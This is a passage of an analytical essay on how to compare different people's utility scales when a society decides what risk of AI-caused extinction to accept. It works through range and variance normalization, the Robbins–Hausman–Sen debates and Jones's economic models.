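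The opposite reply is to include every conceivable alternative, feasible or not. Peitler and Schlag prove a second theorem for this approach and support it with an example from the economist David Pearce. Five children in a kindergarten face two options, x and y. Four prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness and will die under x but be cured under y. If we look only at x and y, we see four preferences against one. To see that an extra toy is trivial and a death is not, we have to compare x and y with unavailable outcomes in which one of the other four children dies.

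The example is persuasive because the outcome it adds, dying, is about equally terrible for each child and so makes a good common zero. In the AI example, however, the sixty dread torment far more than the forty do. Putting torment at the bottom of the sixty's scale, level with extinction at the bottom of everyone else's, makes the sixty's ordinary fear of dying look minor. So we still need to know which outcomes are equally far apart for different people before we can tell whether a longer list improves the comparison.

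A list of everything conceivable also needs somebody to decide what is conceivable. Peitler and Schlag criticize an earlier theory that takes the relevant outcomes as given, because a planner could justify nearly any decision by handpicking them. Their own theorems tie the list either to the menu or to all possible alternatives in a given setting. But people have not agreed on a list of possible futures for the AI decision, so someone who wanted the cautious people to count for less could add torment to the list.

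### Giving everyone an equal say

Range normalization uses only the two extremes of a person's scale and ignores how likely they are and where the other outcomes fall between them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this its main flaw. They mostly discuss how a person should weigh moral theories she is unsure about, which raises the same problem of comparing scales. In one of their examples, Sophie gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism on which the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1% to a theory on which acts are either permissible or absolutely wrong, and lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalization makes a lie on the second theory as bad as those ten billion lives on the first. Sophie must then tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even if her family will die as a result.

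They instead propose variance normalization, which rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance. The variance of a person's utilities is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean. The aim is to give every theory, or every person, an equal say, and they offer two ways to define "equal say" precisely.

One argument for variance normalization starts with a person who is indifferent between all options. She assigns every option the same utility, so she doesn't affect how the options rank in the sum. We can therefore measure a person's influence by how far her utility is from complete indifference. With two options, a person's utilities are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and indifferent people lie on the diagonal, where both coordinates are equal. Someone who gives the options −4 and 1 is about 3.5 units from this line, while someone who gives them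 3 and 4 is about 0.7 units away. With any number of options, the nearest indifferent point assigns every option the person's mean utility. The straight-line distance to it is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean, which is the standard deviation times a constant. Giving everyone the same distance therefore gives everyone the same variance.

This proof depends on how we measure distance. If distance is the largest single difference between two sets of utilities, the same argument leads to range normalization. If distance is the sum of all the differences, the argument leads to equalizing the average distance from the median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but they admit this choice is not obviously correct.

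Their other proof uses voting power. Suppose we know nothing about the rest of society and add one more person with a very small weight. She can reverse society's ranking of two options only if they were almost tied, and the chance that they were close enough is proportional to the difference between them on her own scale. When she reverses the ranking, she gains that difference, so her expected gain from the pair is proportional to the difference squared. The sum of the squared differences over all pairs is a multiple of the variance, so equal variances mean equal expected gains. If we counted only how often she changes the result, we would equalize the average absolute difference between options instead.

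Neither proof shows that people's preferences are equally strong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave this open and suggest that a society might use such a method for fairness even if some people's preferences were much stronger.

### How variance normalization weights the three outcomes

For the AI decision, we can begin by giving catastrophe, the pause and success equal importance in the calculation. With utilities of 0, 1 − r and 1, the mean is (2 − r)/3, and the variance is:

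[0² + (1 − r)² + 1²]/3 − [(2 − r)/3]² = (2/9) × [1 − r(1 − r)]

Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives everyone's utilities the same variance, so a person's weight in the social threshold is proportional to 1/√(1 − r(1 − r)).

This weight varies little, from about 1 when r is near 0% or 100% to a maximum of 1.15 when r is 50%. People in the middle get slightly more weight because they rate the pause about halfway between the extremes, which makes their utilities less spread out. Among the hundred people, the weights are 1.005 for the most cautious group, 1.048 for the middle group and 1.015 for the boldest, and the threshold is again 13.3%.

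The two methods differ once the list grows. The table below compares them for the hundred people. When torment is on the list, the forty others again consider it exactly as bad as extinction.

| Outcomes on the list | Range normalization | Variance normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, pause and success, equally weighted | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| The same plus torment, all four equally weighted | 27.7% | 28.9% |
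| The same plus torment at 1% of the total weight | 27.7% | 19.5% |
| The same plus torment at 0.1% of the total weight | 27.7% | 14.6% |
| Success split into ten equally good versions, all twelve outcomes equally weighted | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| Catastrophe split into ten equally bad versions, all twelve outcomes equally weighted | 13.3% | 16.0% |

If all outcomes have equal weight, variance normalization handles torment no better than range normalization does. But it lets us give a remote outcome a small weight, which reduces that outcome's influence. However, the threshold then also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Counting ten kinds of extinction as ten outcomes instead of one can change the threshold, even though it changes nobody's preferences and has no effect under range normalization.

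Variance normalization therefore needs a measure over the options, which sets how much each one counts. The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of method. If catastrophe and the pause each have half the weight and success has none, the method makes the distance between catastrophe and the pause equal for everyone, and the threshold is 76.6%, the higher of the two extremes found before. If the pause and success each have half the weight and catastrophe has none, the method makes the distance between the pause and success equal for everyone, and the threshold is 1.6%, the lower extreme.

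Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the probabilities a person would give to facing each option before learning anything about the world. These do not change as she gains experience, so the scale stays the same from one decision to the next. Comparisons between people require everyone's scale to use the same probabilities. They see no new problem in this, because adding up preferences coherently already requires a shared view of the probabilities. They concede that people would often find the method hard to apply, since they would need to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options. In the AI decision, deciding how much weight catastrophe should have in such a measure is close to deciding how likely it is, and estimates of that differ widely.

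### Why people would exaggerate

The calculations so far assume that people report their preferences truthfully, but range normalization gives them a reason to exaggerate. At a 5% probability of catastrophe, an honest person with an r of 10% adds 0.05 to the case for going ahead. If she claims that she would accept any risk at all, she puts the pause at 0, level with catastrophe, and adds 0.95. An honest person with an r of 1% subtracts 0.04. If he claims that he would accept no risk, he puts the pause at 1 and subtracts 0.05.

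Suppose everyone does this. Each supporter adds 1 − p and each opponent subtracts p, so going ahead wins whenever the share of people who favour it is larger than p. Among the hundred people, 40% favour going ahead at any risk between 1% and 10%, and only 10% favour it above that. The threshold is therefore 10% instead of 13.3%. At a risk of 12%, society would pause, though it would have gone ahead if everyone had answered honestly.

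People could even misreport their order of preference. An opponent could put the pause at 1 and both other outcomes at 0, as if a perfectly safe AI were no better than extinction, while a supporter could put the pause at 0 and the others at 1. Each person then adds or subtracts exactly 1, and the sum becomes a majority vote, with a threshold of 1%. When torment is on the list, the sixty cautious people can also recover their full weight by falsely denying that they fear it.

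Variance normalization removes the incentive to exaggerate, but only under certain conditions. Pushing utilities towards 0 and 1 usually increases their variance, so the method shrinks them again. Suppose a person does not know which choice her answers will affect, as in the argument about voting power. Her expected benefit then depends on the sum, over all pairs, of each difference she reports times the true difference. If the variance of her report is fixed, this sum is largest when the reported differences are proportional to the true ones, so she does best by answering honestly. If her r is 10%, claiming an r of 0 would raise her expected benefit by about 4% under range normalization but lower it by about 0.4% under variance normalization.

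In a survey about AI risk, however, people know which choice their answers will affect. At a 5% risk, the person with an r of 10% can still claim to accept any risk. This claim raises her contribution about eighteenfold under variance normalization, almost as much as under range normalization. If everyone who favours going ahead claims an r of 100% and everyone else claims 0, all the weights are equal, and the threshold is 10% under either method.

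When the list of outcomes is long, variance normalization can even make things worse. Suppose there are a hundred equally weighted outcomes, and a person claims, in order to get the AI, that the pause is terrible and the other ninety-nine are equally good. The pause is then about ten standard deviations below the rest on her scale. Someone who honestly considers half the outcomes equally good and the other half equally bad has a gap of only two standard deviations. Range normalization would give both people a gap of 1.

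## What could justify treating two people's scales as equal

Even if everyone reports their preferences honestly, giving their utilities equal ranges or equal variances is only a convention unless people's scales really are equal in some sense that matters. In the society of a hundred, Carla would accept a catastrophe risk of at most 1%, and Bruno would accept up to 97%. If the distance from catastrophe to success is the same for both, their joint threshold is 49%. If the distance from catastrophe to ordinary life under a pause is the same, it is 94%, and if the distance from the pause to success is the same, it is 2%. A successful argument has to establish which of these distances is the same for both, or by how much Carla's and Bruno's distances differ.

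### Equal capacity for satisfaction

In the early twentieth century, many English economists argued that moving money from the rich to the poor raises total utility. They reasoned that a person values an extra pound less as her income rises, so a pound should do more good for a poor person than for a rich one. As Robbins (1932) pointed out, the premise only compares what extra pounds are worth to the same person at different incomes, so it implies nothing about what they are worth to anyone else. If two observers disagree about which of two goods a man prefers, they can ask him or watch him choose. But if they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000, neither method will settle it, and nor will a blood test, because it doesn't measure satisfaction.

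Western democracies nevertheless assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as courts assume that people are equally responsible for what they do. Robbins thought this assumption convenient but impossible to prove. If someone claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste, we could call that hateful, but we could not refute it. A similar claim would greatly affect the AI decision. Bruno and Carla's threshold would be 88% if his distance between catastrophe and success were ten times hers, and about 10% if hers were ten times his.

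Robbins was willing to let economists keep comparing people's utilities, but he wanted them to admit that the assumption of equal capacity comes from ethics. In a 1938 article, which Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes, he called himself a provisional utilitarian and said that political calculations that do not treat people as equal are mostly "morally revolting".

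Someone who accepts this assumption still has to decide what people have an equal capacity for. If Carla and Bruno have the same age, health and income, Robbins's wording suggests that ordinary life is equally good for both, which gives a threshold of 94%. But their circumstances would also be similar after a success, so its benefits should be equal too, which gives a threshold of 2%. The two can't both be true on these scales, because Carla and Bruno differ in r. For people who want different things, equal capacity has to mean something else, such as an equal distance between each person's worst and best outcomes. Karni and Weymark interpret it this way, but similar circumstances then no longer explain why the distances are equal.

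Other economists have looked for a unit that observers could measure. One candidate is the smallest difference a person can notice, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. According to *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market*, people's inability to notice very small differences makes their utility scales almost unique, so the smallest noticeable difference can serve as a common unit. The paper shows that comparing people's utilities this way is meaningful, but it does not recommend basing policy on these comparisons.

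Suppose Carla can tell two gambles apart if their chances of success differ by a tenth of a percentage point, and Bruno only if they differ by a full point. She has 1,000 noticeable steps between catastrophe and success, and he has 100, so her weight is ten times his and the threshold is about 10%. But it's hard to see why noticing smaller differences should give someone ten times as much say in whether to risk everybody's life.

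### If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that one popular theory of well-being leaves no choice about how to compare people. On this theory, a person is well off to the extent that the world is as she prefers it to be, whatever she feels about it. His argument has three premises:

1. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, the zero–one rule is the only way to compare people's well-being.
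2. The zero–one rule is unfair.
3. A theory of well-being is untenable if it does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

He concludes that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences.

The first premise depends on taking the theory literally, so that a person's utility shows only how high an outcome stands in her own ranking. When Carla and Bruno each get the best outcome they can conceive of, both have all their preferences satisfied. Sevilla (2009) explains in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* that we would need information about something other than preferences to hold that Bruno is nevertheless better off. By the same reasoning, they are equally badly off at the bottom of their rankings. Their choices between gambles then place every other outcome between these two points.

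The rule works only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom. Someone for whom every extra century of life is as good as the one before has no best outcome, so the rule cannot set her scale. Hausman also applies the rule to everything a person has conceived of, not just the three outcomes of the AI decision. A vivid fear of torment can therefore reduce Carla's weight, as it did for the sixty cautious people earlier. Hausman accepts that a person's imagination affects the comparison, but he blames the theory of well-being for this, not the rule.

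Sevilla gives an example that supports the second premise. Two people each have their top choice, but one is depressed and the other happy. The zero–one rule treats them as equally well off, and would do so even if we could read their minds and see the difference. If success left Bruno depressed and made Carla very happy, it would still count as 1 for each of them, as long as both ranked it first.

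In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a reply to Hausman, Weintraub (1996) argues that his arguments for the first premise fail. She also argues that the third premise, if correct, would undermine other plausible theories of well-being. The theory that well-being is pleasure might be one of them. Nobody has direct access to another person's pleasures, and Sevilla considers the problem of comparing them unsolved. If a theory had to provide acceptable comparisons to be tenable, this one would be hard to defend too.

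The first premise also depends on whether having all their preferences satisfied can matter more to one person than to another, in the way that one full glass can hold more water than another. Hausman would answer that, on a strict preference theory, the degree to which preferences are satisfied is all there is to compare. That may be right, but it makes the theory less attractive as an account of what is good for people.

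Neither side of this debate gives much support to a 49% threshold for Carla and Bruno. If Hausman's argument succeeds, the zero–one rule is unfair and preferences don't measure well-being, so even r shows only what people would choose, not what would be good for them. If Weintraub is right about the first premise, preferences may still measure well-being, but Hausman has not shown that we must compare them using the zero–one rule.

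### Imagining being someone else

Another approach asks a judge to compare living as different people, with each person's own tastes and values. For example, would the judge rather be Carla under a pause or Bruno after a success? Economists call such preferences extended preferences. If the judge can also choose between gambles on these lives, a single von Neumann–Morgenstern scale covers both people and gives the missing ratio between their individual scales.

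Suppose two judges both assign catastrophe a utility of 0 for Carla and Bruno, and both respect each person's own r. The judges differ only in how good they think success would be for Carla and for Bruno.

| | Carla: pause, success | Bruno: pause, success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 99, 100 | 1.5, 50 | 33% |
| Second judge | 49.5, 50 | 3, 100 | 65% |

If we average their numbers, a success is worth 75 to each person and the threshold is 49%. But the judges' units are arbitrary. If we multiply all the second judge's numbers by ten, his preferences stay the same, but the threshold from the averages rises to 62%. We would have to compare the judges before we could average their scales. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) notes that if comparisons between people are matters of opinion, combining those opinions looks like a social choice problem itself.

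Hausman also doubts that a judge's preferences are good evidence of who is better off. A judge might prefer to be Bruno because she admires courage, even if she thinks Carla has the better life. If she prefers to be Bruno because she believes he is better off, she has already compared their well-being, so her preference cannot be the basis for the comparison. Sevilla objects that the method assumes perfect sympathy, and therefore that a judge can know what both lives are like.

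*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) argues that people have some practice comparing well-being across different minds. A woman who says she enjoys playing the piano more now than as a teenager is comparing two minds with different tastes. Someone who saves money, starts therapy or decides whether to try an addictive drug is choosing between future selves who may want different things. Pivato therefore considers models in which each person can accurately compare only minds similar to her own, but many overlapping comparisons link people who are very different.

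Carla and Bruno would need a chain of this kind, or a judge who has held both their views. One candidate is a man who would have accepted a 1% risk at thirty and accepts a 97% risk at eighty. He can compare the two views only if he accurately remembers how much his life meant to him at thirty, and the comparison is harder because his circumstances have changed along with his preferences.

### Counting years of life

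Even if observation leaves several comparisons open, the choice between them need not be arbitrary. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that incompatible translations of a language can fit everything its speakers do, but linguistic conventions still let us settle on one. According to List, we can settle comparisons of utility in a similar way, by giving certain states moral significance or by tying utility to something observable.

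The AI decision needs a common unit as well as a significant state that has the same value for everyone, such as extinction at 0. Years of life are an obvious candidate for the unit, because anyone can count them. Health economists already use quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as a fraction. On the simplest life-year scale, immediate death is 0 and every year of life counts the same for everyone.

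Suppose Carla and Bruno each have 40 years left to live, or 800 if the project succeeds. If only years of life matter, going ahead is better at any risk below 95%, since 1 − 80/1,600 = 0.95. This threshold is close to Bruno's limit but far above Carla's. If she values each of her 40 ordinary years equally, her r of 1% implies that the extra 760 years are worth about as much to her as five more months of ordinary life.

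A defender of the scale could reply that Carla has become used to the idea of a short life. Sen warns that people who live with lasting deprivation may adjust their desires to what seems possible, so that satisfied desires can hide how badly off they are. Perhaps Carla wants no more than 80 years because few people have ever had much more. But she may also have thought carefully about long lives and concluded that an ending gives a life its shape. Neither explanation affects the life-year scale. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) asks what justifies using the same index, such as quality-adjusted life-years, for people with very different goals.

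We could respect Carla's preferences by using years only to set the unit, but the threshold then depends on which years we use. If 40 ordinary years count as 40 for each person, success is worth 40.4 to Carla and 1,333 to Bruno, and the threshold is again 94%. If the 760 extra years instead count the same for each person, the threshold is again 2%.

Still, years of life contain information that r leaves out. Suppose Bruno has an r of 97% because he is dying and has one year left instead of 40. With ordinary years as the unit, the pause is worth 1 to him and success about 33, while Carla's numbers stay at 40 and 40.4. The threshold falls from 94% to 44% because this scale gives less weight to the dying man. Fleurbaey and Hammitt object to this kind of disadvantage.

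### Rough comparisons

All these approaches try to find an exact rate of exchange between people, but some decisions don't need one. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only two extremes, full comparability of people's well-being and none at all. Yet we often make judgments that need only partial comparability. In his later lecture, Sen gives the example of Nero, who supposedly enjoyed watching Rome burn. We don't need to know exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with any one Roman's suffering to accept that he gained less than all the other Romans together lost.

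The AI decision has similar cases. A society might have 99 people like Carla and one like Bruno, and face a 50% risk of catastrophe. If it goes ahead, Bruno gains 0.47 of the distance between catastrophe and success on his utility scale, and each of the others loses 0.49 of that distance on hers. Going ahead would raise the sum of utilities only if Bruno's distance were more than 103 times theirs. Anyone confident that the ratio is smaller can conclude that a pause is better.

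Sen's method, as Pivato describes it, replaces a single set of weights with a range of them. One option is better than another if its weighted sum of utilities is higher for every set of weights in the range. If the ranking depends on which weights are used, the method leaves the choice open. When the range includes all positive weights, only unanimous preferences settle a choice, and when it contains just one set, the method is an ordinary utilitarian sum.

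For the original hundred people, we can start from the range-normalized scale and suppose that anyone's true distance between catastrophe and success may be up to twice anyone else's. Everybody's weight then lies between 1 and 2. To find the highest possible threshold, we give a weight of 2 to the ten boldest people and 1 to the others:

(60 × 1 × 1% + 30 × 1 × 10% + 10 × 2 × 97%) / (60 + 30 + 20) = 23/110 = 20.9%

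For the lowest, we give a weight of 2 to the sixty most cautious and 1 to the others:

(60 × 2 × 1% + 30 × 1 × 10% + 10 × 1 × 97%) / (120 + 30 + 10) = 13.9/160 = 8.7%

The thirty people in the middle have a weight of 1 in both cases. Their r of 10% lies between the lowest and highest thresholds, so a larger weight would raise the lowest and lower the highest. Going ahead is therefore better whenever the risk is below 8.7%, and a pause is better whenever it is above 20.9%. This leaves a range of about 12 percentage points undecided, compared with 96 if we required unanimity.

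| How much larger one person's distance may be than another's | Range of possible thresholds |
|---|---|
| Always equal | 13.3% |
| Up to 1.5 times | 10.4% to 17.3% |
| Up to 2 times | 8.7% to 20.9% |
| Up to 5 times | 4.6% to 37.2% |
| Up to 10 times | 2.9% to 52.9% |
| No limit | 1% to 97% |

The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% risk. At that risk, going ahead is better for all possible weights as long as nobody's distance is more than about 4.5 times anyone else's. The mean estimate was 16.2%, and at that risk a pause is better for all possible weights only if nobody's distance is more than about 1.4 times anyone else's.

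The limit in these results also needs a justification. Extended preferences could provide one even when judges disagree, since Sen suggests basing partial comparisons on what different points of view share. If every judge thinks that no person's distance is more than twice another's, they can all accept the range from 8.7% to 20.9% without averaging their scales.

But the range also depends on which distance we treat as roughly equal for everyone. If we choose ordinary life, and again allow differences of up to a factor of two, the threshold lies between 63.5% and 85.5%. If we choose the step from the pause to success, it lies between 1.3% and 2.1%. None of the three ranges overlap, so a modest allowance for error cannot make up for choosing the wrong distance.

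Pivato's examples of policies that rough comparisons can settle include disaster relief and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. In these cases, we can see that some people have far more at stake, or that many more people stand to lose than to gain. But Carla and Bruno may be neighbors in equally good health, in which case their circumstances give us little idea of how their distances compare.

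When the risk falls inside the undecided range, the next step depends on why we cannot compare people exactly. Pivato considers two possibilities, that a true comparison exists but nobody knows it, and that no exact comparison exists. If a true comparison exists, we could use each person's expected weight. If we also have no reason to think that the distance between catastrophe and success is greater for any particular person than for anyone else, everyone's expected weight is the same and the threshold is again 13.3%. But we may know just as little about how much ordinary life is worth to different people, and treating those expected values as equal instead would give a threshold of 76.6%.

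## How risk attitude and size of benefit get mixed in one number

Every comparison so far has started from r, which reflects both how much a person would gain from a success and how she feels about gambling with her life, so two people can give the same r for different reasons.

### Two people who accept a 50% risk

Suppose we could measure how good a life is without asking anyone about gambles. We call this quantity welfare and scale it so that catastrophe is 0 and ordinary life under a pause is 1 for everybody.

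Nora thinks success would be worth 2 normal lives. She is neutral towards risk, meaning she always chooses the option with the highest expected welfare. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, going ahead gives her 0.5 × 2 = 1 normal life on average, the same as pausing, so her r is 50%.

Felix thinks success would be worth 10 normal lives. If he were neutral towards risk, he would accept a risk of up to 90%. But he dislikes gambling, and he assigns a utility of w^0.301 to a life with welfare w. Success then has a utility of 10^0.301, or 2, and the pause has a utility of 1. His r is 1 − 1/2, which is also 50%.

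| | Catastrophe | Pause | Success | Gain from success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's welfare | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Felix's welfare | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Nora's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Felix's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Nora and Felix would make the same choice between any two gambles on these three outcomes, although Felix stands to gain nine times as much welfare as Nora. Any method that scales utilities using only these choices must give them the same utilities, whether it equalizes ranges, variances or the distance between two chosen outcomes.

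Giving Felix a larger weight would not change the average threshold, because both people's thresholds are 50%. If we instead sum expected welfare, going ahead is worth (1 − p) × (2 + 10) normal lives to the pair and pausing is worth 2, so the threshold is 1 − 2/12, or about 83%.

A very high r is just as ambiguous. In the society of a hundred, ten people accept a risk of up to 97%. If they are neutral towards risk, success is worth about 33 normal lives to each of them. If they enjoy gambling and their utility is w², success is worth only 5.8 normal lives, because 5.8² is about 33. If they are cautious and their utility is √w, it is worth about 1,111. If the other ninety people are neutral towards risk and we add up everyone's expected welfare, the society's threshold is 34% when the ten are gamblers, 76.6% when they are neutral and 99.1% when they are cautious. So r alone can't identify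 a utility monster, because a taste for risk can make someone look like one and caution can make a real one look no different from her neighbours.

We can observe people's incomes and the length of their lives, but not their welfare. Suppose Felix takes smaller and smaller risks for each further century of life. He may dislike gambling, or he may think that later centuries would add less to his life than earlier ones. Standard economic theory treats these two explanations as the same thing. As *What is risk aversion* explains, in this theory anyone who prefers $50 for sure to an even chance of $0 or $100, and makes similar choices at other amounts, must have a utility scale on which each extra dollar counts for less.

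### The Sen–Weymark critique

Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities derived from people's preferences over gambles, whereas utilitarianism adds up welfare. Harsanyi still believed that his theorem supported utilitarianism. In the 1970s Sen objected that nothing in the theorem connects the two quantities, and the economist John Weymark later formalized the objection.

If a set of numbers ranks a person's possible lives correctly, so do their square roots or cubes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is special only because its average predicts her choices between gambles. Sen therefore asked why this should also make it the correct measure of how much better one life is than another.

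The answer affects how society should distribute welfare, even without any risk. Suppose two people share Felix's attitude to risk, and one has a welfare of 10 while the other has 1. Their total welfare is 11 and their total utility is 2 + 1 = 3. If each had 5.5 instead, their total welfare would still be 11, but their total utility would be about 3.3. A utilitarian who adds up welfare is indifferent between these distributions, while Harsanyi's rule, which adds up utility, ranks the equal one higher. In terms of welfare, his rule looks like prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Welfare vs. Utility* (Dietrich, 2025) comes to a similar conclusion and describes utility as a hybrid of welfare and attitude to risk.

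Harsanyi replied impatiently that if Sen agreed that society should maximize a weighted sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen had written a dialogue in which one character asks what welfare numbers could mean if they don't come from gambles, and complains that he can't relate them to anybody's behaviour. The other replies that the numbers express his own view, based on introspection, of how well off people are, and that the first character's comparisons between people have no better basis in behaviour.

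Harsanyi's reply is partly convincing for the choice between going ahead and pausing. If society should follow the utilities, its threshold for Nora and Felix is 50% whatever we call the numbers. But what we call them matters when we ask who would benefit more. Suppose there were a safe version of the AI's medicine, but only enough for one of them. Judged by the utilities, they would benefit equally, although Felix would gain 9 normal lives and Nora only 1.

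Economists did not argue much about Sen's objection at first. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), those who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept the objection without examining it further, and those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

One way to defend Harsanyi is to argue that utility does measure welfare. This defence relies on what the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, which holds that the best prospect for a person is the one with the highest expected good. If this is true, a person who correctly judges what is best for her is neutral towards risks to her own good. Felix, as described above, would be making a mistake. Either he should accept a risk of up to 90%, or success is only twice as good for him as ordinary life.

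Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, accepts that expected utility theory alone does not establish that utility measures goodness. He looks for support in how different kinds of evaluation fit together. Utilities are used to weigh a person's good across uncertain outcomes, and by Harsanyi's theorem the same numbers also add up across people. Broome extends this reasoning to good at different times. If a single scale can be used for all three, there is a good case for treating it as the scale of goodness itself.

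Broome also doubts that people have a clear idea of how much better one thing is than another before they think about gambles. The philosopher Hilary Greaves builds on this doubt with an example in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. A team has to store a delivery of cubic packages, and someone asks whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the side length, and no if it means twice the volume. Everyone knows which of two cubes is bigger, but ordinary language doesn't settle what "twice as big" means.

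Greaves thinks "well-being" was indefinite in the same way before the 1940s. People could say that one life was better than another, and even that $100 helps a poor person more than a rich one, but these comparisons were consistent with several scales. On this view, Harsanyi was free to pick one of them and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on that scale. Greaves calls Sen and Weymark's critique a "semantic storm in a teacup" because their question, whether utility really is well-being, has no definite answer.

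A critic could answer by finding a definite scale that doesn't rely on gambles. Greaves considers three candidates:

- We could count the distinct levels of happiness between two states, if there is a finite number of them.
- We could use whatever physical quantity turns out to produce happiness, such as how fast certain neurons fire.
- We could split a life into parts, such as health, education and housing, and choose the scale on which the contributions of the parts add up.

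The first two assume that well-being is happiness, and the third works only if the value of each part doesn't depend on the others, which Greaves finds implausible for parts like these. Gambles also have an advantage over brain measurements, because the risk worth taking for a change has some connection with how important the change is. Brain measurements may lack that connection, since there could be many more distinct levels of happiness between two states that seem almost equally good than between two that seem far apart.

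Weymark had earlier responded to a related defence by Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that they point to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it gives Harsanyi's conclusion the moral support it needs.

Greaves's argument gives us good reason to be suspicious of the number 10 in Felix's case. If the number only reflects his impression that success would be ten times as good as ordinary life, it may be no more definite than "ten times as big" is for cubes. But it could also stand for something we can count. If success gives Felix 400 more healthy years and Nora 40, the difference between them is real, even if people disagree about how much it should count.

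As Greaves acknowledges, accepting Bernoulli's hypothesis would still not settle the weights in Harsanyi's sum. If the hypothesis is true, ordinary life is halfway between catastrophe and success for both Nora and Felix, but the distance from catastrophe to success could still be five times as great for him as for her.

The hypothesis that utility is welfare puts pressure on prioritarians, because it implies that a sum of utilities gives no extra weight to the worse off. *Prioritarianism for prospects* argues that they should reject one of the basic assumptions behind the additive theorem rather than the hypothesis. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome recommends never using "utility" to mean a person's good, because the word's double meaning has led economists, and more recently philosophers, into mistakes.

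### One parameter for wealth and survival

The same mixing occurs in economic models of AI, where it can change the acceptable risk of extinction by a factor of ten or more. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of this risk society should take in return for faster growth. He sets death at 0 and gives a year of life with consumption c the following utility:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

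The parameter γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, controls how sharply the utility curve flattens as people get richer. The constant ū raises the utility of being alive above that of death. Jones sets ū so that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption, based on estimates of about $250,000 for the year of life and $40,000 for the consumption.

If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7, however rich people become. The first doubling therefore provides half of all the value that more wealth could add. The same formula determines which gambles a person would accept. She would risk losing at most a third of her consumption for an even chance of doubling it, because 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 6. She would accept at most a 1 − 6/7, or 14%,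 risk of death to go from today's consumption to unlimited wealth.

Once Jones has fixed the value of a year of life today, γ determines three different things: how a person values wealth, gambles with money and gambles with survival. No value of γ describes someone who thinks that great wealth would keep making life better but who hates risking her life.

In Jones's first model, society decides how long to use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss from another 1% risk then equals the gain from another 10% growth. This ratio starts at 6. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), it rises with the logarithm of consumption and reaches 10 after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4),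 about one in three. If γ is 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to its starting level. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk.

A second model has a single risk of extinction at the start and compares the AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, assuming that the AI does not reduce deaths from other causes. Jones finds that far higher risks become acceptable if the AI does reduce those deaths.

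| γ | First model: total risk | Second model: 10% yearly growth | Second model: infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 33% | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

For γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1% rather than the 14% calculated above, because ordinary growth would bring part of the gain anyway. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. The answer also depends on the probabilities. If the yearly risk in the first model is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times as much, so the best choice is not to use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

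Economists usually estimate γ from how people save, invest and insure themselves. Applying these estimates to extinction requires a further assumption. How carefully someone manages her savings is weak evidence of how much risk she would accept for a chance at a much longer or richer life, and nobody has observed people choosing between extinction and unlimited wealth. Growiec and Prettner also base their cautious conclusion on what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion. Their finding that the planner would pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk of extinction depends less on the shape of the curve. It holds even if utility has no upper limit, in which case she may accept some of that risk.

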